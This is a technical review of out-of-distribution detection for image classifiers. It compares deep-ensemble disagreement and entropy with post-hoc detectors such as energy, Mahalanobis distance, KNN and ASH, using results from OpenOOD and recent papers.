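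Disagreement looks worse by FPR@95 than by AUROC. With every score under the same convention, its FPR@95 on iNaturalist was 90.05%, compared with 59.22% for a single network's entropy. On Colorectal the figures were 88.66% and 41.10%. Both scores did poorly on Near-ImageNet-200, at 84.18% and 82.33%. On Noise, disagreement had the higher AUROC, but its FPR@95 was about 13 points worse.

Ensemble entropy gave different results from disagreement. It beat the single network's entropy on all nine sets, by 1.52 points on Near-ImageNet-200 and 1.41 on iNaturalist. The common claim about ensembles fits the absolute scores, which were 91.05% on iNaturalist and 79.70% on Near-ImageNet-200, but not the gain from using an ensemble, which was about the same on both sets. The largest gains did come on distant sets, with 3.34 points on Noise and 3.17 on Textures.

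### Why disagreement added so little

Xia and Bouganis tested whether disagreement between ensemble members helps separate OOD from ID images beyond what the members' average entropy already does. They compared disagreement on ID and OOD images with the same average entropy and found nearly identical distributions, except that Textures images had slightly more disagreement.

Disagreement also varied much less from image to image than average entropy did, so ensemble entropy mostly followed average entropy. Among the OOD images with the highest average entropy, disagreement was low. Xia and Bouganis conclude that disagreement fails because average entropy works: unfamiliar images make each member unsure, and unsure members have trouble contradicting one another. (They write that average entropy is "much lower" on OOD data, but they must mean higher, since high average entropy is what flagged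 those images so successfully.)

If disagreement adds no signal, including it in the score might hurt detection. Average entropy, which leaves disagreement out, had a higher AUROC than ensemble entropy on six of the nine sets, though most of the differences were tiny. Its clearest gain was on iNaturalist, where AUROC was 0.62 points higher and FPR@95 fell from 57.19% to 52.31%. Ensemble entropy had the higher AUROC on Textures, Noise and ImageNet-O, with a lead of 1.28 points on Noise.

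Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similar pattern in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. They compared CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10, and ImageNet with ImageNet-V2, measuring disagreement as the variance of the members' predictions. The variance was higher on the shifted images, consistent with the usual explanation, but the difference almost disappeared between images with the same average uncertainty. The shifted datasets contain new photographs of the training classes, so these comparisons test covariate shift. Xia and Bouganis extend the finding to new classes.

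### The ImageNet-O exception

Disagreement had the highest AUROC of all the scores in the study only on ImageNet-O, at 79.41%, and it came second there on FPR@95. Its AUROC lead over ensemble entropy was 0.24 points, which is too small to mean much on a set of 2,000 images. Its 2.90-point lead over a single network's entropy is more reliable, because the single networks varied by only 0.7 points.

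The images in ImageNet-O were chosen because a trained ResNet made confident predictions on them, which may explain this result. This selection filters out the images that leave a network unsure, the (0.5, 0.5) cases, which entropy is good at catching. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members are individually more confident on the remaining images and so can disagree, as when one predicts (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.01, 0.99). They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement can catch models that confidently copy an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it.

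Whether disagreement beats a single network seems to depend on whether the ensemble members are confident and wrong in different ways. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the table better than an explanation based on difficulty. ImageNet-O and Near-ImageNet-200 were about equally hard for ensemble entropy, at 79.17% and 79.70%, yet disagreement beat a single network on only one of them. An ordinary set of new classes, near or far, will contain some images that produce such errors, but a detector that used only disagreement would miss many of the others.

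### Members as separate detectors

If disagreement isn't a good sign of unfamiliarity, the gain from an ensemble needs another explanation. Xia and Bouganis propose one that treats a network with an entropy threshold as a binary classifier sorting images into ID and OOD. The five members make different errors at this task, so averaging their scores reduces those errors, just as averaging their class probabilities reduces ordinary classification errors.

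Averaging the members' entropies still relies on differences between members, specifically differences in confidence. Suppose an ensemble trained on cats and dogs sees an airplane, and one member predicts (0.5, 0.5) while another predicts (0.9, 0.1). The second member's low entropy makes the airplane harder to detect, and averaging partly corrects for this. The average is the same whether the second member gave its 90% to cat or to dog. Disagreement, by contrast, depends on which classes the members favour.

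They support the idea with Jensen's inequality. First they turn a member's score U into a probability that the image is OOD, using a linear formula aU + b, so that averaging the scores also averages the probabilities. Let P_m be the probability that member m then assigns to the correct answer, ID or OOD. Because −log is a convex function,

−log((1/M) Σ_m P_m) ≤ −(1/M) Σ_m log P_m

The left side is the log loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average log loss of the members. The averaged detector's log loss is therefore never higher than the members' average.

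The inequality is correct, but the published results are AUROCs and FPR@95s, and it guarantees neither. An invented example with three members and two images shows how far log loss can part from AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. The numbers are probabilities of being OOD:

| Image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| OOD | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

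Members 1 and 2 rank the two images correctly by a small margin, and member 3 ranks them wrongly by a large one, so the members' average AUROC is 67%. The averaged detector ranks the pair wrongly, which gives it an AUROC of 0%, but its log loss is 0.92, better than the members' average of 1.17. The inequality also compares the ensemble with the average member, so it doesn't rule out that one of the five was better alone.

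Noise reduction may explain the AUROC gains more directly. If each member's score is a part shared by all members plus its own random noise, averaging five members keeps the shared part and cuts the noise variance to a fifth. If the scores also follow bell curves of equal width for ID and OOD images, with the OOD curve centred higher, less noise means a higher AUROC. Under those assumptions, the members' own noise would have to make up about 16% of the score variance on Near-ImageNet-200 and 21% on iNaturalist to produce the gains in the table. These figures are rough because entropies don't follow bell curves exactly, but differences of that size between separately trained networks seem quite plausible.

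The best evidence for the explanation is that average entropy, which contains no disagreement term, beat single-network entropy on every set, by 1.57 points on Near-ImageNet-200 and by 2.0 to 2.5 points on the other eight. That gain is hard to attribute to disagreement. However, Xia and Bouganis do not count how often the members' detection errors coincide, which would have tested the explanation directly.

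### Averaging a stronger score

If an ensemble works by averaging detectors, it should also improve detectors that don't use entropy. Xia and Bouganis tried this with the energy score, −log Σ_k exp(v_k), which uses the logits v_k before the softmax discards their overall level. They computed energy for each member and took the mean. These are the AUROCs, again in percent:

| OOD set | Energy, single network | Average energy | Ensemble entropy |
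|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 75.96 | 77.60 | 79.70 |
| iNaturalist | 90.78 | 92.43 | 91.05 |
| Textures | 92.93 | 94.55 | 91.86 |
| Colorectal | 98.25 | 99.08 | 93.63 |
| ImageNet-O | 77.10 | 78.64 | 79.17 |
| Mean of all nine | 88.56 | 90.16 | 88.21 |

Averaging improved the energy score on all nine sets. The gain was 1.64 points on Near-ImageNet-200 and 1.65 on iNaturalist, so the ensemble helped this score about as much with close classes as with distant ones. Average energy had the highest mean AUROC of any score in the study and the highest AUROC on seven of the nine sets.

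The two exceptions were Near-ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-O. On Near-ImageNet-200, average energy had a lower AUROC than ensemble entropy and was even slightly behind the entropy of a single network, at 78.18%. The two ensemble scores were closer by FPR@95, with 80.47% for average energy and 80.85% for ensemble entropy. Energy is a weaker score than entropy on these close classes, at least by AUROC, and averaging it over five networks doesn't make up the difference.

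Contrary to the common claim, an ensemble scored by entropy ranked better on the close classes than on most of the distant ones, although its absolute AUROC was poor on the close classes and high on the distant ones. Ensemble entropy was 3.74 points ahead of single-network energy on Near-ImageNet-200 but 4.62 points behind on Colorectal, even though it took five networks to compute. Single-network energy also had the higher AUROC on Caltech-45, Textures, Colonoscopy and Noise.

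These results come from one ensemble of one kind of network on one set of 200 classes. The single-network figures are averages over five training runs, but there was only one ensemble, so differences of a few tenths of a point between ensemble scores could easily change with new seeds.

### Tests on other networks

Xia and Bouganis note that Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales found in 2021 that disagreement was a weak detection score on ImageNet. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) also reports that, for ordinary ensembles, a score averaged over pairs of members detected new inputs less well than ensemble entropy did. It attributes this to the members of ordinary ensembles being too alike for such a score to work.

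Christensen and colleagues recently tested both scores with EfficientNet, another family of convolutional networks. They held out the last three classes of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, trained on the other seven, and treated the held-out classes as OOD. This is a near-OOD test because the held-out classes come from the same dataset as the training classes. They expected disagreement to be the more informative score, but average entropy often had the higher AUROC. They report these results in charts, without exact figures.

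The networks also varied in size, from 4 million to 41 million parameters. Larger networks classified more accurately and detected the held-out classes better. As the networks grew, disagreement shrank faster than ensemble entropy, until it made up only about 20% of that entropy in the largest models. This fits poorly with the view that disagreement drives detection, since detection improved while disagreement's share fell. Adding ensemble members raised that share again.

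Disagreement did better in a transformer ensemble, where it roughly matched ensemble entropy. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 with four different seeds and tested the ensemble on CIFAR-10. Disagreement had an AUROC of 82.5%, compared with 81.9% for entropy, but entropy had a slightly better FPR@95, at 56.7% compared with 57.0%. These differences are too small to favour either score, given that they come from a single run.

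Turkoglu and colleagues also tested their own less resource-intensive ensemble, whose members share most of their weights and differ mainly in how strongly they scale certain directions in those weights. In this ensemble, entropy had a higher AUROC than disagreement (83.9% against 82.7%). They nevertheless describe disagreement as the more informative score for OOD detection, because its average was 3.4 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, while that of entropy was only 3.0 times as high. But a ratio of averages doesn't determine how well a score ranks individual images.

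The reported averages help show when the ceilings on disagreement matter. For the ordinary ensemble, the average OOD image had an ensemble entropy of 1.247, made up of 0.893 average entropy and 0.354 disagreement. With 100 classes and four members, disagreement could have reached 1.39, so neither ceiling limited it on a typical image.

The tie on CIFAR-10 conflicts less with the ResNet results than it may seem to. CIFAR-10 is a near-OOD set for CIFAR-100, and disagreement was also fairly close to entropy on Near-ImageNet-200. Disagreement did much worse than entropy on iNaturalist and Colorectal, but Turkoglu and colleagues did not test their transformers on such distant images.

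*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) includes both near and far sets, using satellite images and a spiking transformer, a network that communicates in discrete pulses. Its ensembles save computation by attaching several output heads to each network. Training the heads to disagree, instead of using the ordinary loss alone, raised the AUROC of the disagreement score by 2.06 points on the near set and 2.46 on the far set. These gains don't show whether disagreement becomes a better score than entropy.

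## Energy, Mahalanobis distance and feature norm

The energy score, averaged over five ResNets, had the best mean AUROC in Xia and Bouganis's study. But a single trained network is enough to compute it, as well as Mahalanobis distance, feature norm and the other post-hoc detectors that ensembles compete with. These detectors differ mainly in whether they use the logits, the features in the second-to-last layer, or both.

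### Energy

The energy of an input with logits v₁, …, v_K is

E(x) = −log(exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_K))

and a higher value suggests OOD. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (10, 0, 0) and another the logits (3, −7, −7). The second list is the first with 7 subtracted from every entry, so the softmax turns both into the same probabilities, with 99.99% for the first class. MSP can't tell the two images apart. Their energies are about −10 and −3, which makes the second image much more suspect.

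Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class shows how the two scores are related:

E(x) = log MSP − v_max

Energy therefore combines the network's confidence with the size of its largest logit. Because log MSP lies between −log K and 0, the largest logit usually dominates. OpenOOD v1.5 also includes a detector that uses the largest logit alone, and on ImageNet-1K its AUROCs were within 0.6 points of energy's on both the near- and far-OOD groups.

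The weakness of energy comes from training. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't directly constrain the overall level of the logits, and whether ID images end up with a higher level than OOD images depends on the architecture and the training recipe.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) measured FPR@95 on 44 ImageNet networks, with ID as the positive class. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, had an FPR@95 of 40.1% with energy and 41.7% with MSP when pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Without that pretraining, it had 90.9% with energy and 61.4% with MSP. Energy's performance also varied widely in *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026), where its average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% across 11 ImageNet networks.

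### Feature norm

The last layer computes each logit from the feature vector f, using a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class:

v_k = w_k·f + b_k

If f has length r and direction u, each logit is v_k = r(w_k·u) + b_k. The length r is the feature norm, and it scales the part of every logit that depends on the image.

Suppose the cat-and-dog network has only two features, with weights (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog and no constants. These three feature vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length:

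| Features | Norm | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 81.8% | −2.20 |
| (4, 1) | 4.12 | 95.3% | −4.05 |
| (8, 2) | 8.25 | 99.8% | −8.00 |

A longer feature vector makes the image look more familiar by both scores. From the second row to the third, MSP can rise only slightly because it is already near its maximum, while energy nearly doubles in magnitude. Energy can therefore still rank images by feature norm when the network is almost certain about all of them.

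The effect of the norm on energy also depends on direction. Differentiating with respect to r gives

dE/dr = −(p₁(w₁·u) + … + p_K(w_K·u))

so lengthening the vector lowers energy only if the average of w_k·u, weighted by the class probabilities, is positive. That is the usual case for a confident prediction, since the weights of the predicted class tend to point the same way as the features.

A feature-norm detector ignores the logits and flags images with short feature vectors. Park and colleagues (2023) argued that the norm is equivalent to a confidence score and is typically smaller for OOD images. Müller and Hein objected that the evidence for this comes mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long. They found some off-the-shelf ImageNet networks whose OOD features were longer than their ID features, and on such a network the detector would rank ID images as more likely to be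 OOD than the actual OOD images.

OpenOOD's main tables have no row for plain feature norm. The closest is GradNorm, a detector that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021. GradNorm takes a loss that would push the prediction towards equal probabilities for all K classes, L = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k, and measures how strongly the last layer's weights would respond to it. The derivative of L with respect to logit v_k is p_k − 1/K, and with respect to the weight joining feature j to class k it is (p_k − 1/K) f_j. Adding up the absolute values over all the weights splits the score into two factors:

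GradNorm = (Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|) × (Σ_j |f_j|)

The second factor is a feature norm, computed by adding absolute values instead of squares. A high product suggests ID.

The first factor is a rather coarse measure of confidence. With ten classes, a fully confident prediction gives 1.8 and an even split between two classes gives 1.6, even though MSP falls from 100% to 50%. With 1,000 classes, both predictions give nearly 2. When the network puts nearly all its probability on a few classes, GradNorm therefore ranks images mostly by feature norm.

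On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm had an AUROC of 72.96% on near-OOD and 90.25% on far-OOD. On CIFAR-10 it got 54.90% and 57.55%, little better than guessing, while MSP on the same networks got 88.03% and 90.73%. For these ResNets, feature norm seems to help detect ImageNet's far-OOD images but helps very little with CIFAR-10's OOD images. Energy got 87.58% and 91.21% on CIFAR-10, so it must depend on more than the norm.

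### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and uses only the features. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed it as an OOD score in 2018. They used several layers of the network, but later work has mostly kept to the second-to-last one. There, the detector first computes the mean feature vector of each class c from its N_c training images:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ f_i, summed over the training images i of class c

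It then computes one covariance matrix for all classes together, from the deviations of all N training images from their own class means:

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_i (f_i − μ_c)(f_i − μ_c)ᵀ

For a test image with features f, the squared distance to class c is

d_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

and the OOD score is the smallest of these distances. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ makes a gap count for less in a direction where training features already vary a lot. If the features are uncorrelated and one has a variance of 4 within classes, a gap of 2 in that feature adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance.

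After this scaling, a feature that has nothing to do with the classes counts as much as one that separates them. A familiar object in unusual conditions can then end up farther from its class than an unfamiliar object in ordinary conditions. Ren and colleagues proposed a correction in 2021, the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts the distance d₀ to that Gaussian:

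relative distance = min_c d_c − d₀

Suppose the first of two features separates cats from dogs and the second reflects the lighting. Cats centre on (−4, 0), dogs centre on (4, 0), and both features have a variance of 1 within each class. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the single Gaussian centres on (0, 0). Its variance is 1 + 4² = 17 for the first feature, because it has to cover both classes, and 1 for the second. Three test images get these scores:

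| Image | Features | Distance to nearest class | Distance to single Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in odd lighting | (4, 3) | 9 | 9.94 | −0.94 |
| Fox | (1.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.13 | 6.12 |
| Noise | (4, 30) | 900 | 900.94 | −0.94 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance rates the dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution than the fox. In the relative distance, the lighting terms cancel exactly, and the fox scores much higher than the dog. But relative distance gives the noise image the same score as the dog, while plain distance would easily detect it.

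Both effects show up in OpenOOD's results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The relative form of Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC over the plain form from 55.44% to 76.99% on near-OOD, and by less on far-OOD, from 74.25% to 86.38%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) breaks the far-OOD results down by dataset. The relative form was much better on iNaturalist's plants (87.24% against 63.67%) and on OpenImage-O (85.84% against 69.27%), but worse on Textures (86.08% against 89.80%). Like the noise image, though to a lesser degree, close-ups of patterns may differ from ordinary photographs largely in directions that don't separate ImageNet's classes.

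OpenOOD also lists MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of one network and, despite its name, is not a deep ensemble. On ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was 49.67% for near-OOD detection and 67.52% for far-OOD detection.

### Mahalanobis++

Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein found that on a SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the detector failed to flag 58.2% of the images in NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD set. On another transformer with only 84.5% accuracy, it failed to flag 31.3%.

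If SwinV2-B's features were Gaussian, their lengths would be almost constant within a class, because the squared length of a vector with about a thousand random components stays close to its expected value, here the trace of Σ plus the squared length of μ_c. The actual lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and the Mahalanobis distance increased with length for both ID and OOD images. Many NINCO images had short features, so their distances were small and they were mistaken for ID. A feature-norm detector instead treats short features as a sign that an image is OOD.

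For example, suppose the dogs centre on (2, 0), both features have a variance of 1, and an ordinary dog photograph has long features, (6, 0). Its squared distance from the centre is 4² = 16. A plain black image produces little activity in the network, so its features are (0.1, 0.2) and its squared distance is only 3.65. A threshold above 16, which is needed to accept the dog, also accepts the black image.

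Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. The dog becomes (1, 0), exactly the direction of its class, while the black image becomes (0.45, 0.89), well away from it. On SwinV2-B, the share of NINCO images that the detector accepted as ID fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The shared covariance also fitted the individual classes better. The 5% of ID images that the detector wrongly rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634, so the errors were less concentrated in a few classes.

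Plain Mahalanobis distance can fail on images that look nothing like a photograph, such as an all-black image. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein had earlier built 17 "unit tests" from synthetic images that any detector ought to catch, such as images of a single colour. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images as in-distribution. Plain Mahalanobis distance failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP. Mahalanobis++ passed all 17 on all three networks.

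Across 44 networks and OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. MSP averaged 52.7%. Mahalanobis++ helped on 41 of the networks, and two of the three exceptions were transformers whose feature lengths were already well behaved. Normalising the features helped the relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering its average from 41.8% to 38.9%.

On NINCO alone, the averages were 42.9% for Mahalanobis++, 43.2% for the normalised relative distance and 58.9% for MSP. This is a large near-OOD improvement on a set with few labelling problems. However, 20 of the 44 networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which SSB-hard takes its "new" classes. With Mahalanobis++, ConvNeXt-B had an average FPR@95 of 24.3% when pretrained this way and 44.6% when not. Some of that difference may come from better features in general, and some from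 the network having already seen the test classes.

### ViM, nearest neighbours and ASH

ViM finds the directions in feature space that contain most of the variation among the training images, then measures the length of the part of a test image's features that lies outside them. It scales this length to the size of a typical logit and appends it to the logits as an extra "none of the above" class. The probability of that class ranks images in the same order as the scaled length plus the energy, so ViM can detect an image with unusual features even when its logits look normal.

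The nearest-neighbour detector, usually called KNN, stores the normalised features of the training images and scores a test image by the distance from its features to the k-th closest stored features. It doesn't assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, but it needs the stored features at test time. Zhang and colleagues list its memory use and running time as drawbacks.

ASH sets most of a late layer's activations to zero, adjusts the rest, and computes energy from the resulting logits. ReAct is similar but caps unusually large activations, which limits how far a few extreme features can lower the energy of an OOD image.

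### Results in OpenOOD v1.5

Each cell shows the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC, in percent. The ImageNet-1K results use one pretrained ResNet-50, and the other columns average three training runs of a ResNet-18. The CIFAR-100 near-OOD figures for KNN, ReAct and ASH are OpenOOD's results as copied in *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025).

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
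|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |
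| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 80.77 / 80.39 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

No detector is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet-1K but among the worst on CIFAR-10, where KNN is best on near-OOD and ViM on far-OOD. Lee and Kang reimplemented several of the detectors and ran them on the same ResNet-50. Their near-OOD AUROCs for MSP, energy and ViM were within 0.01 points of OpenOOD's, so differences in code are unlikely to explain the ranking.

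Subtracting MSP's AUROC from each detector's shows where the improvements lie:

| Detector | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | +0.64 | +2.01 | −0.13 | +4.24 |
| Mahalanobis | −21.58 | −8.37 | −20.58 | −10.98 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.12 | +5.16 | +0.97 | +1.15 |
| GradNorm | −10.14 | −8.62 | −3.06 | +5.02 |
| ViM | −5.29 | +3.94 | −3.94 | +7.45 |
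| KNN | −0.09 | +4.64 | −4.92 | +4.95 |
| ReAct | +0.50 | +2.63 | +1.36 | +8.44 |
| ASH | −2.07 | +2.82 | +2.15 | +10.51 |

On ImageNet-1K, seven of the eight detectors beat MSP on far-OOD, by up to 10.51 points. Three beat it on near-OOD, by at most 2.15 points. ViM and KNN improved on far-OOD, but on near-OOD ViM lost about four points and KNN about five. Most of the single-network detectors therefore show a pattern much like the one people attribute to ensembles, with good results on far-OOD inputs and disappointing ones on near-OOD inputs.

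Mislabelled test images somewhat reduce the measured near-OOD gains. If a method gains equally on every dataset in a group, the contamination rates that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein counted would leave about 79% of its true gain in the near group and 89% in the far group. ASH's true gains would then be about 2.7 points on near-OOD and 11.8 points on far-OOD, so contamination explains little of the gap between them.

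Sorting the ImageNet datasets by difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause, because a dataset on which many detectors beat MSP by a wide margin would tend to end up in the far group. But the CIFAR groups don't depend on difficulty, and on CIFAR-100 every detector in the table also compared better with MSP on far-OOD than on near-OOD. The pattern is less consistent on CIFAR-10, where KNN gained 2.61 points over MSP on near-OOD and 2.23 on far-OOD, and relative Mahalanobis distance gained 1.77 and 1.47.

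Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD progress has been slow partly because researchers designed and tested their detectors mainly on far-OOD data. Some of the difficulty may also come from the network itself. Training the ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%, the highest in their study. Its far-OOD AUROC rose only from 95.74% to 96.05%. The near-OOD gain from AugMix was larger than the gain from switching from MSP to ASH.

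The ranking also depends on the architecture. ASH and ReAct did much worse on two transformers than on the ResNet-50, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better on the transformers. In Müller and Hein's comparison, a version of ASH let through an average of 90.7% of OOD images across the 44 networks, while random guessing would let through 95%. Most of these detectors were designed for convolutional networks, which Zhang and colleagues think partly explains why the architecture matters.

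### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Lee and Kang provide a more recent ranking, which averages over 11 ImageNet networks, both convolutional networks and transformers, and six CIFAR-100 architectures. It includes their own detector, VarRatio. The cells again give near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent:

| Detector | ImageNet-1K, 11 networks | CIFAR-100, 6 architectures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.17 / 85.24 | 78.06 / 74.95 |
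| Energy | 71.75 / 78.52 | 78.53 / 76.98 |
| KNN | 76.05 / 89.66 | 78.00 / 80.05 |
| ViM | 76.86 / 91.20 | 75.35 / 81.27 |
| ReAct | 75.74 / 86.49 | 77.81 / 78.66 |
| GEN | 79.89 / 90.09 | 78.94 / 77.19 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.93 / 92.28 | 75.38 / 81.23 |
| VarRatio | 81.98 / 93.82 | 76.54 / 82.84 |

VarRatio uses the same normalised distances as Mahalanobis++ and computes

log(min_c d_c) − log(Var_c d_c)

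where the variance is taken over the classes. If z and m_c are the features and the class mean after rescaling so that the covariance is the identity, then d_c = ‖z‖² − 2z·m_c + ‖m_c‖². The first term is the same for every class. Provided the class means have similar lengths, the variance depends on how unevenly the features line up with them. A dog photograph points towards "dog" and away from many other classes, so its distances vary a lot. An image that lines up with no class in particular has nearly equal distances, and the small variance raises its score.

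Averaging over many networks changes the methods' ranking considerably. With OpenOOD's ResNet-50, Energy matched MSP on near-OOD and beat it on far-OOD, but on average it does worse than MSP on both. ReAct no longer leads on near-OOD. Mahalanobis distance was 20 points behind MSP on near-OOD, but is 2.76 points ahead once the features are normalised, and VarRatio is 4.81 points ahead.

GEN, which computes a modified entropy from the class probabilities, nearly matches Mahalanobis++ on near-OOD without using the features. But Lee and Kang used the test images to choose the best setting of GEN, KNN, ViM and ReAct for each network, so the scores for these four methods are somewhat inflated. VarRatio and Mahalanobis++ have no such setting.

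Gains over MSP are still larger on far-OOD than on near-OOD data. On ImageNet, VarRatio gained 8.58 points on the far group and 4.81 on the near group. On CIFAR-100, it gained 7.89 points on far-OOD but lost 1.52 on near-OOD, where Mahalanobis++ lost 2.68. GEN had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, less than one point above MSP.

RankOOD tackles near-OOD by retraining the classifier, so it isn't a post-hoc detector. Denipitiyage and colleagues start from the observation that a network's less likely answers follow a pattern. When the top answer is "cat", "dog" may usually come second and "airplane" near the bottom. They find a typical order for each predicted class and then train a new network to reproduce it as well as to name the right class. For an order π₁, …, π_K, the additional loss is −log P(π), with

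P(π) = Π_i exp(v_{π_i}) / (exp(v_{π_i}) + … + exp(v_{π_K}))

This is the probability of drawing the classes in that order, one at a time without replacement, using the softmax over the remaining classes at each draw. At test time, the detector penalises an image if its logits rank the classes in an unusual order for its predicted class. For example, the model might confidently classify an unfamiliar animal as "cat", but the detector could still flag the image because "airplane" ranked second.

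RankOOD's AUROCs were 90.21% (near-OOD) and 93.19% (far-OOD) on CIFAR-10, 80.67% and 83.63% on CIFAR-100, and 85.30% and 92.14% on ImageNet-200. Its clearest near-OOD result is on ImageNet-200, where no post-hoc detector in the OpenOOD table beat MSP's 83.34%. RankOOD's FPR@95 there was 50.05%, lower than the 52.30% for outlier exposure, which trains on sample OOD images. On CIFAR-100, RankOOD's near-OOD AUROC was only 0.40 points higher than MSP's.

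Some of this may not come from the ranking idea, because Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 500 epochs, while OpenOOD's baselines were trained for 100. They also describe ImageNet-200 as another name for Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes differ from those in OpenOOD's ImageNet-200. If they trained on the Tiny ImageNet classes, their ImageNet-200 results aren't directly comparable with OpenOOD's.

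Tuning a detector on OOD images is another concern. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to the normalised, rescaled features, using half of the images in each OOD dataset, and tested it on the other half. It reached an average AUROC of 98.91% on ImageNet and 94.51% on CIFAR-100. When they fitted it on all but one of the OOD datasets and tested it on the one left out, the averages dropped to 91.65% and 74.70%, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. The CIFAR-100 result is worse than the 80.84% that VarRatio got on the same test images without fitting anything to OOD data.

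Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's official validation images caused no such inflation on average. This is reassuring for detectors with one setting, such as the k in KNN, although Lee and Kang tested only one score. RankOOD fits a separate weight for each rank it uses, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. OpenOOD's validation images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the two near-OOD test sets, so the weights could partly reflect what Tiny ImageNet images look like. For ImageNet-200, the validation images come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD test set, so RankOOD's near-OOD gain there can't come from tuning on a near-OOD test dataset.

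## How ensembles rank against post-hoc detectors

The main tables of OpenOOD v1.5 have no row for a deep ensemble, so they can't show whether ensembles make larger gains on far-OOD inputs, as single-network detectors do. The original OpenOOD includes results for a deep ensemble, which Yang and colleagues ran alongside more than 30 other methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Scores in the original OpenOOD

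Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC, in percent. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 / 99.4 | 90.6 / 93.2 | 82.7 / 80.7 |
| MSP | 91.5 / 98.5 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.7 / 98.7 | 87.9 / 91.0 | 80.5 / 81.4 |
| Largest logit | 92.5 / 99.1 | 86.1 / 88.8 | 81.0 / 78.6 |
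| Energy | 90.8 / 98.8 | 87.4 / 88.9 | 71.3 / 68.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0 / 98.1 | 66.5 / 88.8 | 51.4 / 70.1 |
| KNN | 96.5 / 96.7 | 90.5 / 92.8 | 79.9 / 82.2 |
| ViM | 94.6 / 99.0 | 88.0 / 92.7 | 74.9 / 82.4 |

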